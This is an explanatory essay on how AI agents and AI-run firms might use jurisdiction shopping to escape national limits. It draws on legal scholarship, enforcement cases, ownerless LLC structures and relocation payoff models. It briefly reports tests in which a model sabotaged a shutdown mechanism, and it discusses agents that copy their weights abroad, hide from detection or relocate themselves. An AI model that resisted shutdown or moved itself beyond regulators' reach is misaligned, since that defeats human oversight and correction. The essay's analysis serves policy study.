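# Regulatory arbitrage and jurisdiction shopping by AI agents across borders

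## Why borders matter for limits on AI agents

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it while the activity itself stays much the same. It is called jurisdiction shopping when it involves choosing the country or state in which to register a company, keep its assets or run its operations. Shipowners and wealthy families have long done this. A newer question, still mostly about the future, is whether AI systems and the companies they run could do it to escape national limits.

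Legal limits on AI systems work only where some authority can find violators and make them pay or stop. Suppose a country requires a licence before an AI system may trade, makes its operator hold capital against losses, and caps how large the system may grow. A system that runs on servers in a second country, through a company registered in a third, may be beyond the reach of the first country's authorities even though its customers and owners are still there.

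### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by using tools, accounts and services. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, uses the word similarly, for advanced systems that can act autonomously to pursue goals. An AI-run firm is a company whose day-to-day decisions AI agents make, whoever owns it. The strict state is the one whose limits the mover avoids, and the host state is the one it moves to. A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts outsiders by offering lighter rules, lower taxes or secrecy.

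*The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes regulatory arbitrage as exploiting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. As a rough test, an AI-run firm is engaging in arbitrage if it re-registers in a haven but keeps selling the same service to the same customers, because only the legal treatment has changed. If it drops those customers and builds a new business abroad, it has relocated in substance as well.

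Much arbitrage is lawful. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* gives the example of Facebook, which once rewrote its user agreement so that less of the data it held would fall under Europe's strict privacy rules. In *Offshore*, the security scholar Brian Nussbaum (2023) gives an illegal example, an oligarch who has looted a Russian mining conglomerate. A trust in Liechtenstein owns a shell company in Jersey, which controls smaller shells in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht in Sardinia and a flat in Miami. Each link might be lawful on its own, but using the chain to hide stolen money from the courts and the tax authorities is a crime.

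Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term "avoision" for conduct between the two, which obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In one of their hypothetical cases, a firm runs its AI models outside the European Union and passes the output to a person who is also outside, whose decision then affects people inside. The firm can argue that nobody used the AI's output in the Union. In mid-2025 they found little documentation of such behaviour in response to the Union's AI Act, so their catalogue identifies loopholes but does not establish how many firms will use them.

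### Claiming authority

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may make rules for people and companies. The most familiar is territory, which lets a state regulate whatever happens inside its borders. An AI firm with a data centre, an office or an employee in a country therefore comes under that country's law.

A state may also regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they go. More than one state can plausibly claim a company as its national, as Oxman (2007) explains in *Jurisdiction of States*. Many common-law countries look to the place of incorporation and many civil-law countries to the company's seat, while for some purposes a state may look to where the controlling owners are. Some governments may therefore still treat an AI-run firm as having its old nationality after it incorporates in a haven.

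A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. In the *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that a state may punish a person whose behaviour outside its territory causes injury inside it. The injury in that case was physical, but according to Oxman, most of the controversy concerns economic effects and the spread of information, because a single act can affect many states at once. An AI agent that sells services online would produce effects of this disputed kind, though some courts have applied the doctrine rather broadly to the internet.

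The location of a server does not by itself determine which jurisdiction's law applies. When Google was sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, it argued that the conduct had occurred in the cloud and on remote servers. Yew and colleagues report that the court declined to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

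The remaining grounds are narrower: harm to a state's nationals abroad, threats to its vital interests (such as counterfeiting its currency), and a short list of crimes, such as piracy, that any state may prosecute. All the grounds together usually allow a strict state to write an extraterritorial rule, meaning a law that governs conduct outside its territory, to cover an AI agent that has left but still serves or harms people at home.

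### Enforcing a rule abroad

Enforcing a rule across borders is much harder than making one. The American Society of International Law's guide for judges, *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), distinguishes the power to prescribe rules from the powers to adjudicate cases and to enforce. It describes enforcement as "primarily territorial". The United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if its legislature had full authority to make the rule and its courts had full authority over the parties. Police also need another state's consent to investigate or make arrests there. But a court can enforce a foreign judgment against assets in its own territory. Someone who moves abroad to avoid a strict state's rule can therefore still lose money left in that state or in a third country willing to help.

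Rules can be hard to enforce against a company that has no assets or offices in the regulator's territory. Clearview AI, an American company, sells access to a database of billions of face photographs taken from the internet. The European Union's data protection law covers firms anywhere that process EU residents' data, and Italy's regulator fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022. Three years later the fine was still unpaid and the data was still on the company's servers, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. An Italian commissioner was working with the US Federal Trade Commission just to notify the company officially. The Dutch regulator also fined Clearview 30.5 million euros, Fortune (2024) reported. Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or legal representatives in the EU, and European authorities have no direct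 power to seize assets or compel payment in the United States, as Solomon (2025) noted.

In March 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the American web forum 4chan £520,000 under the Online Safety Act. Of this, £450,000 was for failing to introduce age checks to keep children from pornography, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* (2026). 4chan refused to pay. It had also sued Ofcom in Washington, where it told the court that it had no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad. The judge dismissed the suit but observed that, if that was true, Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. These remarks were incidental to the ruling and are not binding. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*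 (Byrne, 2026) quotes them at length. It also quotes Ofcom's chief executive, who told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point at which "we won't be able to recover that money".

Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and "defeat" is his word. The wider record is more mixed. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) cites a report from the political site Guido Fawkes that companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Act. Three of the offending sites were running unchanged, but four had blocked British visitors. Fines also fall on firms that resist, so the fined firms don't represent everyone under the law. Byrne says that roughly 200 American platforms received Ofcom's orders and four refused, but this is an advocate's count, and some of the rest may simply have kept quiet.

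If a law aims to protect people at home, a foreign firm that blocks them, as the four sites blocked British visitors, has more or less given the regulator what it wanted, whether or not it is fined. But blocking doesn't achieve the aim of a law meant to cap an AI agent's size or ensure that it is backed by capital, because the agent can shut out the strict state's customers and keep growing elsewhere.

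The strict state can therefore compel a firm abroad only if it has an enforcement hook, meaning something within its power that it can use as leverage, such as a customer, a bank account, a chip supplier or an operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) argues that several governments may claim authority over the same data centre, but whether any of them controls it depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

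### The offshore analogy

Nussbaum expects AI to follow the pattern of offshore finance, in which a network of firms and service providers helps clients avoid tax, hide assets and escape enforcement. He imagines a firm that wants to generate election misinformation with an unprotected text model and sell it to a political party in a neighbouring country. Its home state may forbid this, so a holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm under licence from a firm in Ireland, using training data from a country with little online privacy protection, in a data centre it leases in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey and from there into the offshore financial system.

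Software is like money in that both cross borders electronically, both involve assets that are hard to find or seize abroad, and investigators of either need help from several governments at once. Nussbaum adds that if shipowners can pick a lenient registry for huge, easily tracked vessels, software owners should find it even easier to pick a lenient jurisdiction.

His example proves less than it first appears to, because splitting the service does not take it outside the law. Five jurisdictions have a territorial claim to some part of it. The Brazilian authorities can enter the data centre, which is large and fixed in place, and the buyer, a political party, is in the country whose election is at stake. The firm does benefit, because no single government sees the whole operation and each depends on the others for evidence. That is a serious obstacle, but its size depends on how much the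 governments want to cooperate. Nussbaum is pessimistic on this point. He thinks states will enlist large technology companies as enforcers, much as they enlisted banks against money laundering, and he warns that the effort "may not work very well".

Nussbaum also conceded in 2023 that the most effective systems were expensive and belonged to large firms with a lot to lose. His forecast depended on models becoming smaller and more widespread. The worry has since become common. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an essay of March 2026, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to places with fewer restrictions, and that countries might lower their standards in turn. Neither essay names a developer that has done so. Nussbaum's closest example is OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy, but in that case the company gave up a market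 rather than keeping its customers while avoiding the rules.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that borders will defeat national limits on AI agents has the following premises, each listed with the kind of evidence that would count against it.

1. AI agents can move cheaply. This weakens if movers turn out to need things that travel badly, such as verified bank accounts, licences, scarce chips or staff who have to live somewhere.
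2. Moving pays. The evidence to look for is firms that had a lighter regime on offer and stayed, or left and came back, because customers, investors and dependable courts were worth more to them than the rules cost.
3. Strict states cannot reach those that move. Every foreign firm that paid up, changed its product or closed because a strict state held an enforcement hook counts against this.
4. States competing to host AI will not close the gap together. Joint minimum standards that lasted would count against it, and so would havens that tightened their rules under outside pressure.

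Therefore national limits on AI agents fail.

The argument depends on all four premises. A cheap move gains little if strict states can still enforce their rules against the mover, and if host states adopt common rules, there is nowhere with lighter rules to go. The premises also affect one another. When moving is cheaper, smaller savings can justify it, while a firm that expects to lose its customers by leaving has less reason to go. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* gives a general reason to doubt that moving is worthwhile: laws come bundled with resources, so a firm that wants a country's resources may have to accept its rules as well.

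None of the premises is likely to be true of every firm. Clearview and 4chan support the claim that strict states cannot reach firms that move elsewhere, but only for firms that have no assets in the strict state and little need of its goodwill. Limits can also fail to different degrees. A limit that binds nine in ten firms is still useful unless the danger comes from the firms it doesn't bind.

### Who does the moving

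How well a state can enforce limits on AI agents depends a good deal on who decides to move them abroad. In the simplest case, human owners re-register the company or lease servers elsewhere, and the agents go where the owners put them. Owners have nationalities, homes and bank accounts, which a state can use to put pressure on them. According to heise online's *Clearview*, the company had largely ignored European fines when the Dutch regulator fined it too. The regulator also announced that it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable, though the article notes that experts dispute whether data protection law allows this.

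An agent might also arrange a move across borders for its owners. If told to cut costs, it could compare countries and choose one without anyone having named a haven. The owners would remain answerable in principle, since the law currently places liability on the developers, deployers or operators of AI software, but their intent would be harder to prove. Moving may also become cheaper. Nussbaum describes an offshore world that depends on an "army of lawyers and consultants", and an agent that did even part of their work would open it to much smaller firms.

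The remaining possibility is an agent that decides for itself to move. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a system that earns money, buys its own computing and keeps itself running without ongoing human participation. They consider it a near-term prospect but acknowledge that no full example existed when they wrote in April 2026. Such an agent would have no nationality, because states confer nationality on people and companies. A strict state would have to enforce its limits through the machines the agent runs on, the businesses that supply it and the funds it holds. Qu and colleagues suggest powers to freeze or seize those funds, and say that anyone who materially enables or benefits from the deployment should remain liable.

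The historical record on ships and tax havens concerns human owners. It applies fairly well to AI agents acting on a person's instructions, because a court can still fine or imprison that person. It is a much weaker guide to agents that act on nobody's instructions.

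## What moves when an AI agent relocates

The argument's first premise is that AI agents can move cheaply, but whether they can depends on which part of the agent has to move. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) distinguishes between moving the program, moving the assets and operations, and moving the legal entity, meaning the company in whose name the program acts. Any one of these can cross a border without the other two. The paper is about companies that no human controls, but the distinction works just as well for an AI-run firm with ordinary owners.

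### The program

A program moves across a border by file transfer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer in a little over two hours. The owner can keep the original, so copies may exist in many jurisdictions at once. LoPucki adds that an intelligent program could back itself up abroad, manage its own locations and use encryption to avoid detection.

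All this assumes that the firm has the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. A firm has them if it uses an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, but not if it rents access to a developer's private model. A firm that rents can take its instructions, records and passwords abroad, but the model stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can close the account. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a "single" agent is often a group of running copies based on several different models, and that one conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. Such an agent has no single location to move from, and more than one supplier could cut it off.

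A copy also does nothing until it runs. Arbel and colleagues compare stored weights to DNA in a test tube. The copy needs chips to run, and someone has to pay for them, so running it is harder than the two-hour transfer.

LoPucki acknowledges that governments might regulate programs directly, by finding and destroying the ones that break the rules, but he assumes in his article that they will fail. If governments could stop the program itself, weak company law would matter much less.

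### Assets and operations

An AI-run firm can take its property and business abroad on the same terms as any other owner. It can move money quickly, but licences, leases and supply contracts take longer, and some cannot be transferred at all. The old state keeps power over whatever stays behind, and LoPucki describes two ways states use this power. They can write an extraterritorial rule and enforce it against local assets, as American bankruptcy courts have done to reach debtors' property overseas, or they can require obedience as a condition of doing business in their territory.

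The firm will also need a bank account in its new home, and accounts seem harder to get than companies. LoPucki recounts an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman emailed 54 corporate service providers (businesses that set up companies for clients) in 22 countries. He posed as an international consultant and offered no certified proof of identity. Of the 45 that sent valid replies, 17 were willing to form the company anyway. Only two of those 17 would also supply an anonymous bank account, and five would supply an account without notarised identification.

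Sharman published these results in 2011 and noted that changes in the law might since have closed some of the routes. Even then, the obstacle could be overcome. Sharman opened an online account for a Nevada corporation at one of the five largest American banks with a plain scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. An AI agent has no driving licence, so it would have to borrow one from a willing human or forge one.

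### The legal entity

Changing a company's registration is usually much easier than moving its business. LoPucki describes four ways to do it, none of which requires moving assets, staff or servers.

1. Sale of assets. The firm forms a new company in the host state, transfers everything to it and dissolves the old one. The law rarely prohibits this, and the transfer may leave no public record, but it can trigger taxes and some assets are hard to assign.
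2. Merger. The firm forms a company in the host state and merges into it. The laws of both places must allow this.
3. Conversion. The same company carries on under the host state's law. Delaware lets a foreign corporation do this by filing an election, without winding up its affairs.
4. Domestication, in the special form that Delaware and Nevada offer. A company from outside the United States becomes a local company while continuing to exist under its original law. It then has two legal homes and can renounce either one, which gives it a quick way out if a government turns hostile.

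LoPucki surveyed Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Cayman Islands, Japan, India, China and the Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates to see how common such routes are. Six of the eight let companies enter and leave by at least one of the first three methods. Japan and China offered none of them, but a firm could still put assets into a local company there, later sell those assets and take the money out.

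The law of the place of registration determines who may form a company, what they must disclose and how far humans must take part in running it. Once a company re-registers elsewhere, the old state probably loses control over these matters, but it may still regulate any business the company does there. Re-registering therefore lets a company escape rules that attach to the company itself, but not rules that attach to its activity. A licence to trade attaches to the activity, but a capital requirement could attach to either, so whether a company can escape it by re-registering depends on how the rule is written.

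### Why other countries recognise the new registration

Registering in a haven is useful largely because most other countries recognise the company. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders wherever the company operates. The usual justification is that the company would otherwise face conflicting demands. American states ask a company from elsewhere to identify itself, pay a fee and name an agent who can receive legal papers. LoPucki thinks "internal affairs" is a misleading name, because the same body of law also affects whether creditors can collect from the company's owners and what the police can learn about who controls it.

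Several European countries instead follow the real seat doctrine, which requires a business to incorporate where its administrative centre is. If it hasn't, a court may treat it as unincorporated. It is unclear how the doctrine would apply to an AI-run firm, whose managers are programs on rented chips. A court might place the administrative centre at the data centre or at the home of the company's owner.

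The 1999 *Centros* ruling greatly weakened the real seat doctrine within the European Union. Centros, a company formed in the United Kingdom, did no business there and wanted to operate entirely in Denmark through a branch, which avoided Denmark's stricter rules on minimum share capital. The Danish authorities refused to register the branch. The European Court of Justice held that the refusal violated the treaty that lets companies formed in one member state set up in another.

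*Centros* is probably the best legal precedent for the claim that moving is easy, because the company in that case avoided a capital requirement. If a member state put a capital requirement for AI-run firms in its company-formation law, a firm could avoid it by registering in another member state and still serve the same customers. The requirement would be harder to avoid if the state made it a condition of the licence to carry on the business, because it would then apply wherever the firm was registered.

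The right covers only companies from the European Economic Area and from countries with suitable treaties. A British company in Centros's position could no longer rely on it, because Britain has left the EU. LoPucki thinks this restriction matters little in practice, because an outside company can first move its registration to a member state. He also thinks a 1954 treaty probably gives American companies much the same rights in Germany. California, Japan and India apply their own company law to some foreign-registered companies with close local ties. But California's rules cover matters such as shareholder meetings and the election of directors, which are unimportant in a company that software controls.

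### Putting software in control of a company

Everything so far applies to firms with human owners, whom a strict state can pressure. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows a company with no owners. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they please in a private contract called the operating agreement. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) sets out four steps. One person forms an LLC as its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides, transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the company, and resigns.

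The software can now own property, sign contracts and sue, all in the company's name. Even a simple program, such as one that brokers cloud storage, could do this. It would need a way to hire a lawyer, though, or it would lose by default the first time someone sued it.

The resignation is the controversial step because, under the model statute on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this rule is only a default, which the operating agreement may change or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period the agreement provides.

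Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, thinks courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. As Bayern reports the objection, New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", its drafters clearly had human beings in mind, and judges would prevent the absurd result of a company that has no owner and is controlled by a program. Bayern replies that courts do not treat definitions as operative rules. Virginia and some other states already let people form LLCs without members, so that suppliers can keep ready-made companies for later buyers. Even after dissolution, an LLC still exists during a winding-up period that can last for years.

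Bayern also asks who would bring the case. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover the truth eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It isn't obvious whom the purchase has wronged, or whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too. This is a good argument that courts would find such companies hard to undo, but a weaker argument that they are lawful. Shelf companies don't settle whether they are lawful either, because shelf companies exist to wait for an owner, and Bayern concedes that they differ from a company that runs itself.

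Bayern doesn't need to win the argument, since other arrangements would have much the same effect. Two LLCs could own each other. Or an LLC could have 1,000 members scattered around the world, with an operating agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change and 20 members paid in advance to vote no. Bayern points out that only one state has to accept one of these designs, because other states would then recognize the company under the internal affairs doctrine.

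When LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States, their laws were less permissive than American law. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders from the start, though these could be other companies, and most also required a human somewhere in the structure. LoPucki thinks that in most of them this could be someone hired to follow the program's instructions. Such a person can still be useful to a regulator. In India, for example, a limited liability partnership must designate humans who are personally liable for penalties if it breaks the partnership law.

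Bayern's method removes the owner whom a court could fine or imprison, which deprives a strict state of an important means of enforcement. Bayern stresses that governments can still regulate the company, sue it or have it dissolved. LoPucki is more worried because he expects such companies to do best in crime, where having nobody the state can punish is an advantage.

### Finding out who controls a company

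A state that wants to enforce its rules through owners has to know who they are. In law, a company's beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls it, perhaps through several other companies. Sharman and his colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to providers in 181 countries. According to LoPucki, almost half of the providers did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents.

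LoPucki argues that if registries demanded beneficial owners' names, a company controlled by software would have to admit this or name a false owner. Investigators interviewed for an earlier study said that front men usually confess when the police confront them. But in 2018 LoPucki considered the reform politically out of reach in the United States, citing an estimate that an earlier version of the bill had a 1 per cent chance of passing.

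Congress did pass a disclosure law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021, but the US Treasury later undid most of it. By March 2025 its financial crimes unit had exempted companies created in the United States, leaving only certain foreign companies with a duty to report. Arbel and colleagues cite the exemption as current in January 2026. LoPucki was therefore wrong about whether Congress would pass such a law, but close to right about the result. An AI-run firm trying to keep its owners' names from the federal government would do better to form an American company than to bring in a foreign one, which makes the United States something of a haven in this respect.

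A 2015 European Union directive requires member states to collect beneficial owners' details and make them available to the authorities. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a later rule that had opened this information to the general public, but the authorities kept their access.

Disclosure is one of four reforms that LoPucki believes would be necessary. The others are direct regulation of advanced AI programs, a ban on software controlling companies, and international tracing of money in real time. He doubts that governments will adopt them, partly because places that compete for company registrations lose business when they tighten their rules, and partly because a company can always go to a place that hasn't. Bayern is less fatalistic and says legislatures could repeal the relevant statutes if they had the will. What happened to the American disclosure law suggests that such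 political will may not last.

### A company that people own and AI agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of company that would tie every AI agent to a human. Identifiable people would own the company, and AI agents would run it. A national registry would record the owners together with a cryptographic key. To sign a contract or spend money for the company, an agent would present a digital credential, which the other side could check against the registry almost instantly. The managing agent could give other agents narrower permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid credential as the company's own act, and an injured person could trace it to the owners.

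Owners would normally risk only what they had put into the company, although existing doctrines would let courts hold them liable for more in some cases. Arbel and colleagues also expect the risk of losing the company's property to discipline the agents, because an agent that needs money and chips for its goals has a reason to avoid losing them in a lawsuit.

Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require registration for agents that take public-facing actions, because they don't think enough people would adopt the form voluntarily. Some agents will lie about who they are, some of their trading partners will prefer secrecy, and others will find it convenient not to ask. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle also has no chance to check its credentials beforehand.

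Such a requirement might not survive if firms could choose their registry. An owner who dislikes disclosure could register in a country that has no A-corps, and LoPucki's account of company law predicts that owners would. If the strict state places the duty only on its own companies, I see little to stop them from registering elsewhere.

The result is different if the state also requires businesses at home, such as a bank or a customer, to deal only with agents whose credentials match a registry it accepts. A lax foreign registry would then have to raise its standards, or the companies on it would lose those customers.

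To do this, the strict state would have to refuse recognition to some foreign companies, which goes against the deference behind the internal affairs doctrine. Within the European Union, it might also conflict with *Centros* if a court saw the registry as a rule about forming companies. Such a duty would also not apply to an agent abroad that deals only with people abroad.

### A freight broker in five countries

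A freight broker finds lorries for businesses with goods to ship and keeps a margin on each job. A hypothetical AI-run broker, built on an open-weight model, is registered in the Cayman Islands and keeps the master copy of its weights on a server in Iceland. It rents chips in Malaysia, banks in Singapore and has all its customers in Germany. Germany then passes a law, also hypothetical, that requires AI-run brokers to have a licence and 500,000 euros of capital.

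| Part | State with direct power over it | What that state could do | What the broker would need to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Cayman Islands | Strike the company off | A new company elsewhere, and a transfer of its contracts |
| Model weights | Iceland | Seize the server | Another copy, which the Malaysian data centre already holds |
| Chips | Malaysia | Order the data centre to stop serving the broker | Another supplier with spare capacity |
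| Bank account | Singapore | Freeze the account | A bank that will accept a firm with no human managers |
| Customers | Germany | Forbid shippers to use an unlicensed broker, and seize the money they owe it | A new business in another country |

Germany has direct power over only one of the five parts, and the other four governments may see no reason to help, since the broker has broken none of their laws. But that one part, the German shippers, is the hardest for the broker to replace. It could replace its registration or its Icelandic server quite quickly, but without the shippers it would have no business until it built a new one. Their unpaid invoices are also assets that a German court can reach. The table leaves out the owners. If one of them lives in Munich, Germany may not need to pursue the rest.

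The answer changes if the German law caps the size of the agent instead. The broker could then drop its German customers and keep growing, and Malaysia would be much better placed to stop it, because the agent cannot run without chips. So the premise that moving is easy holds for registration and for weights the firm possesses, but it is doubtful for bank accounts and chips, and mostly false for customers.

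### HavenCo

The hosting company HavenCo opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea a few miles off the English coast. The Bates family, who occupied the platform, had called it an independent principality since 1967, though no government recognised it. HavenCo promised to keep customers' servers there beyond the reach of other countries' courts and banned only a few uses, such as child pornography and spam.

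The company still depended on the states it claimed to have escaped. Its data travelled through networks on land, its fuel and staff came from the shore, and its customers needed ordinary ways to pay. Britain had also extended its territorial waters in 1987 to include the platform.

HavenCo attracted few customers, many of them gambling sites, and its founders fell out with the Bates family, who took over the business. It went offline in 2008 without any government having raided it. Customers had bought protection from outside governments, but the Bates family governed the platform, and customers had no independent court to turn to if the family changed the rules.

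HavenCo is weak evidence against ordinary havens, which have power grids, undersea cables and working courts, but it suggests that a place with hardly any law is a poor home for a business. Such a place would suit an AI agent even less, because the agent would need far more electricity than the websites of 2000 did.

### Agents that would move themselves

An agent that relocated on its own behalf would have to pay for its chips, hold money and find suppliers willing to deal with it. No full example of such an agent existed when Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which an OpenAI model frequently sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. This is some evidence that AI models will resist being switched off, but it doesn't show that they could support themselves financially.

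Arbel and colleagues expect an escaped copy to have trouble buying computing power, because a seller would rather deal with a registered company that it can sue. This is plausible for large, reputable suppliers, but less so for sellers who prefer not to ask questions.

Neither LoPucki nor Bayern documents an agent that chose its own legal home. Bayern's house-buying robot is hypothetical, and in 2019 he called the example fanciful given the technology. LoPucki tested one part of the process by completing a Delaware annual report for a corporation without naming a director. Delaware took his payment and continued to list the company as in good standing. The test didn't involve an AI agent, since LoPucki, a law professor, completed the form himself.

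## When leaving pays

The argument's second premise is that a firm gains by moving. Even an AI-run firm that could re-register in an afternoon has no reason to do so unless lighter rules are worth more to it than what it loses by leaving. That loss depends partly on how the strict state responds. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes this interaction as a game between a government and the companies it regulates.

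### A game in three steps

In the first step, a government decides whether to regulate a technology. It normally starts with rules for conduct on its own territory, where it has police, staff and information. In the second step, companies comply, withdraw from the market or evade. Lancieri and colleagues use "evasion" to mean moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original country, which is much the same as jurisdiction shopping. In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The government and companies may repeat these steps several times before settling into one of four outcomes.

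1. No local regulation. The government thinks the technology is harmless, or that policing evasion would cost more than it is worth.
2. Compliance. Companies adapt their products because evasion is too expensive, or because they expect the government to defeat it.
3. A mixture. Some companies comply and others evade, and the government puts up with the evaders because it cannot stop them all.
4. Withdrawal. The rules are so onerous, and evasion so costly or so unlikely to work, that companies give up the market.

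How easily a company can evade a country's rules depends on what it sells. Drug smuggling can be profitable because drugs are small, valuable and easy to hide, whereas a car has to come through a port where officials can seize it. Digital services don't pass through ports, and online casinos have long served countries that ban them. AI agents' services are also digital, so by this reasoning evasion should be easy.

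Google Books is the clearest example of evasion that worked. Scanning the books was the legally risky step, and Google could do it anywhere. It scanned them in the United States, where it successfully argued in court that the copying was "fair use", a defence that American copyright law allows. European copyright law does not apply to copying done in America, so Google arguably avoided liability in Europe as well, although Europeans could use the finished service.

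The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training done outside the EU. Lancieri and colleagues think this gives companies a reason to train their models elsewhere.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of a government closing a legal gap. An appeals court had ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails it kept in European data centres. Congress then required companies based in the United States to produce data under a warrant or subpoena wherever they store it. Moving the servers no longer helped, because the obligation now fell on the company. The law would have much less effect on a foreign company with no American presence.

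Lancieri and colleagues judge, without counting cases, that evasion seems "relatively rare", even among firms that deliver digital goods. They think this is partly because firms know governments can make evasion costlier by extending their laws. If so, the rarity of evasion is weak evidence of what firms would do if they thought they were out of reach, and the second premise depends heavily on the third, that strict states cannot reach those who move.

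### A fixed cost of compliance

Whether leaving pays depends heavily on how the strict states respond. In a made-up example, an AI-run firm earns 10 million a year before compliance costs of 2 million, so it keeps 8 million if it stays. Moving to a haven would remove the compliance costs but add 0.5 million a year in other expenses, such as foreign lawyers and slower connections. Customers in strict states provide 60 per cent of its profit.

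If the strict states do nothing, the firm makes 9.5 million after moving. If they shut it out of their markets, it makes 6 million less, or 3.5 million. If the probability that they shut it out is *p*, its expected profit is 9.5 − 6*p* million, which is more than 8 million only if *p* is below 25 per cent.

In general, leaving pays if the chance of exclusion is smaller than

(compliance cost − moving cost) ÷ profit from strict states.

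Doubling the compliance cost to 4 million raises the threshold from 25 to about 58 per cent. If strict states provided 90 per cent of the profit instead of 60, the threshold would fall to about 17 per cent. So the more a firm earns from strict states, the more confident it needs to be that it can keep its customers there after leaving.

This calculation assumes that the firm cares only about average profit and that exclusion is the worst penalty it faces. A firm whose owners also risk fines or prison would want better odds before leaving.

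### A cap on growth

The result changes if the rule limits how fast the firm can grow. Suppose the strict states cap its growth at 5 per cent a year, while a firm in the haven can grow at 30 per cent. The compliance and moving costs are unchanged. Suppose also that the strict states shut the firm out on the day it leaves, so it starts again with only the 4 million it earned elsewhere.

| Year after the decision | Profit if it stays (millions) | Profit if it leaves and loses the strict states (millions) |
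|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 18.8 |

In the fourth year, the firm that left begins to earn more annually than the firm that stayed, even though its exclusion was certain. Its total earnings over the first five years are about 3.5 million lower, but it makes up the difference in the sixth. An owner who needs money soon might therefore stay, but a patient owner, or an agent pursuing a long-term goal, would leave.

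This result assumes that the firm keeps its compute and its means of payment. Growth of 30 per cent a year nearly quadruples a business in five years. To grow that much, the firm would need many more chips, enough new customers in the lenient states, and some way to collect money from them.

Slower growth abroad would delay the point at which leaving becomes more profitable, but not prevent it. If a shortage of chips held the firm to 20 per cent growth a year, its yearly profit would overtake what it would have earned by staying in the sixth year instead of the fourth. At 10 per cent, this would take nineteen years. A fixed compliance cost can be too small to justify losing 60 per cent of the firm's customers, but the profit lost to a cap compounds, so it eventually outweighs the loss of those customers if the firm can grow faster elsewhere. Threatening to close a market therefore works better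 for enforcing a licence fee or a reporting duty than a limit on size.

### Did polluters move?

AI-run firms are too new for anyone to have measured how they respond to such incentives. The closest evidence comes from research on factories. Since the early 1990s, economists have been testing the pollution haven hypothesis, which predicts that polluting production will move to countries with lax environmental rules.

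For most of that time they found little. Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, quotes a major 2014 review that called the effect of current environmental rules on trade and investment "negligible compared to other factors". Most studies found that environmental costs mattered much less than transport, the expense of relocating, access to markets, and the supply of labour and raw materials. Companies also gain from being close to others in their industry.

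The findings conflict even for companies from one country. *Pollution Havens* (2022) describes two studies of American firms. In 2003, Eskeland and Harrison found little evidence that the cost of controlling pollution pushed investment into developing countries, but Hanna found in 2010 that American multinationals significantly increased their foreign output when rules at home tightened.

A larger study, summarised in the OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices*, followed 3,364 listed manufacturers in 24 countries from 1995 to 2008. It used energy prices as a proxy for environmental policy, since most climate and air pollution rules eventually raise them. When energy at home became 1 per cent more expensive relative to energy in China, firms' foreign assets rose by about 0.5 per cent. The researchers estimated that a carbon tax of $55 a tonne, imposed only by developed countries,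 would raise the foreign share of firms' assets by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 27 per cent.

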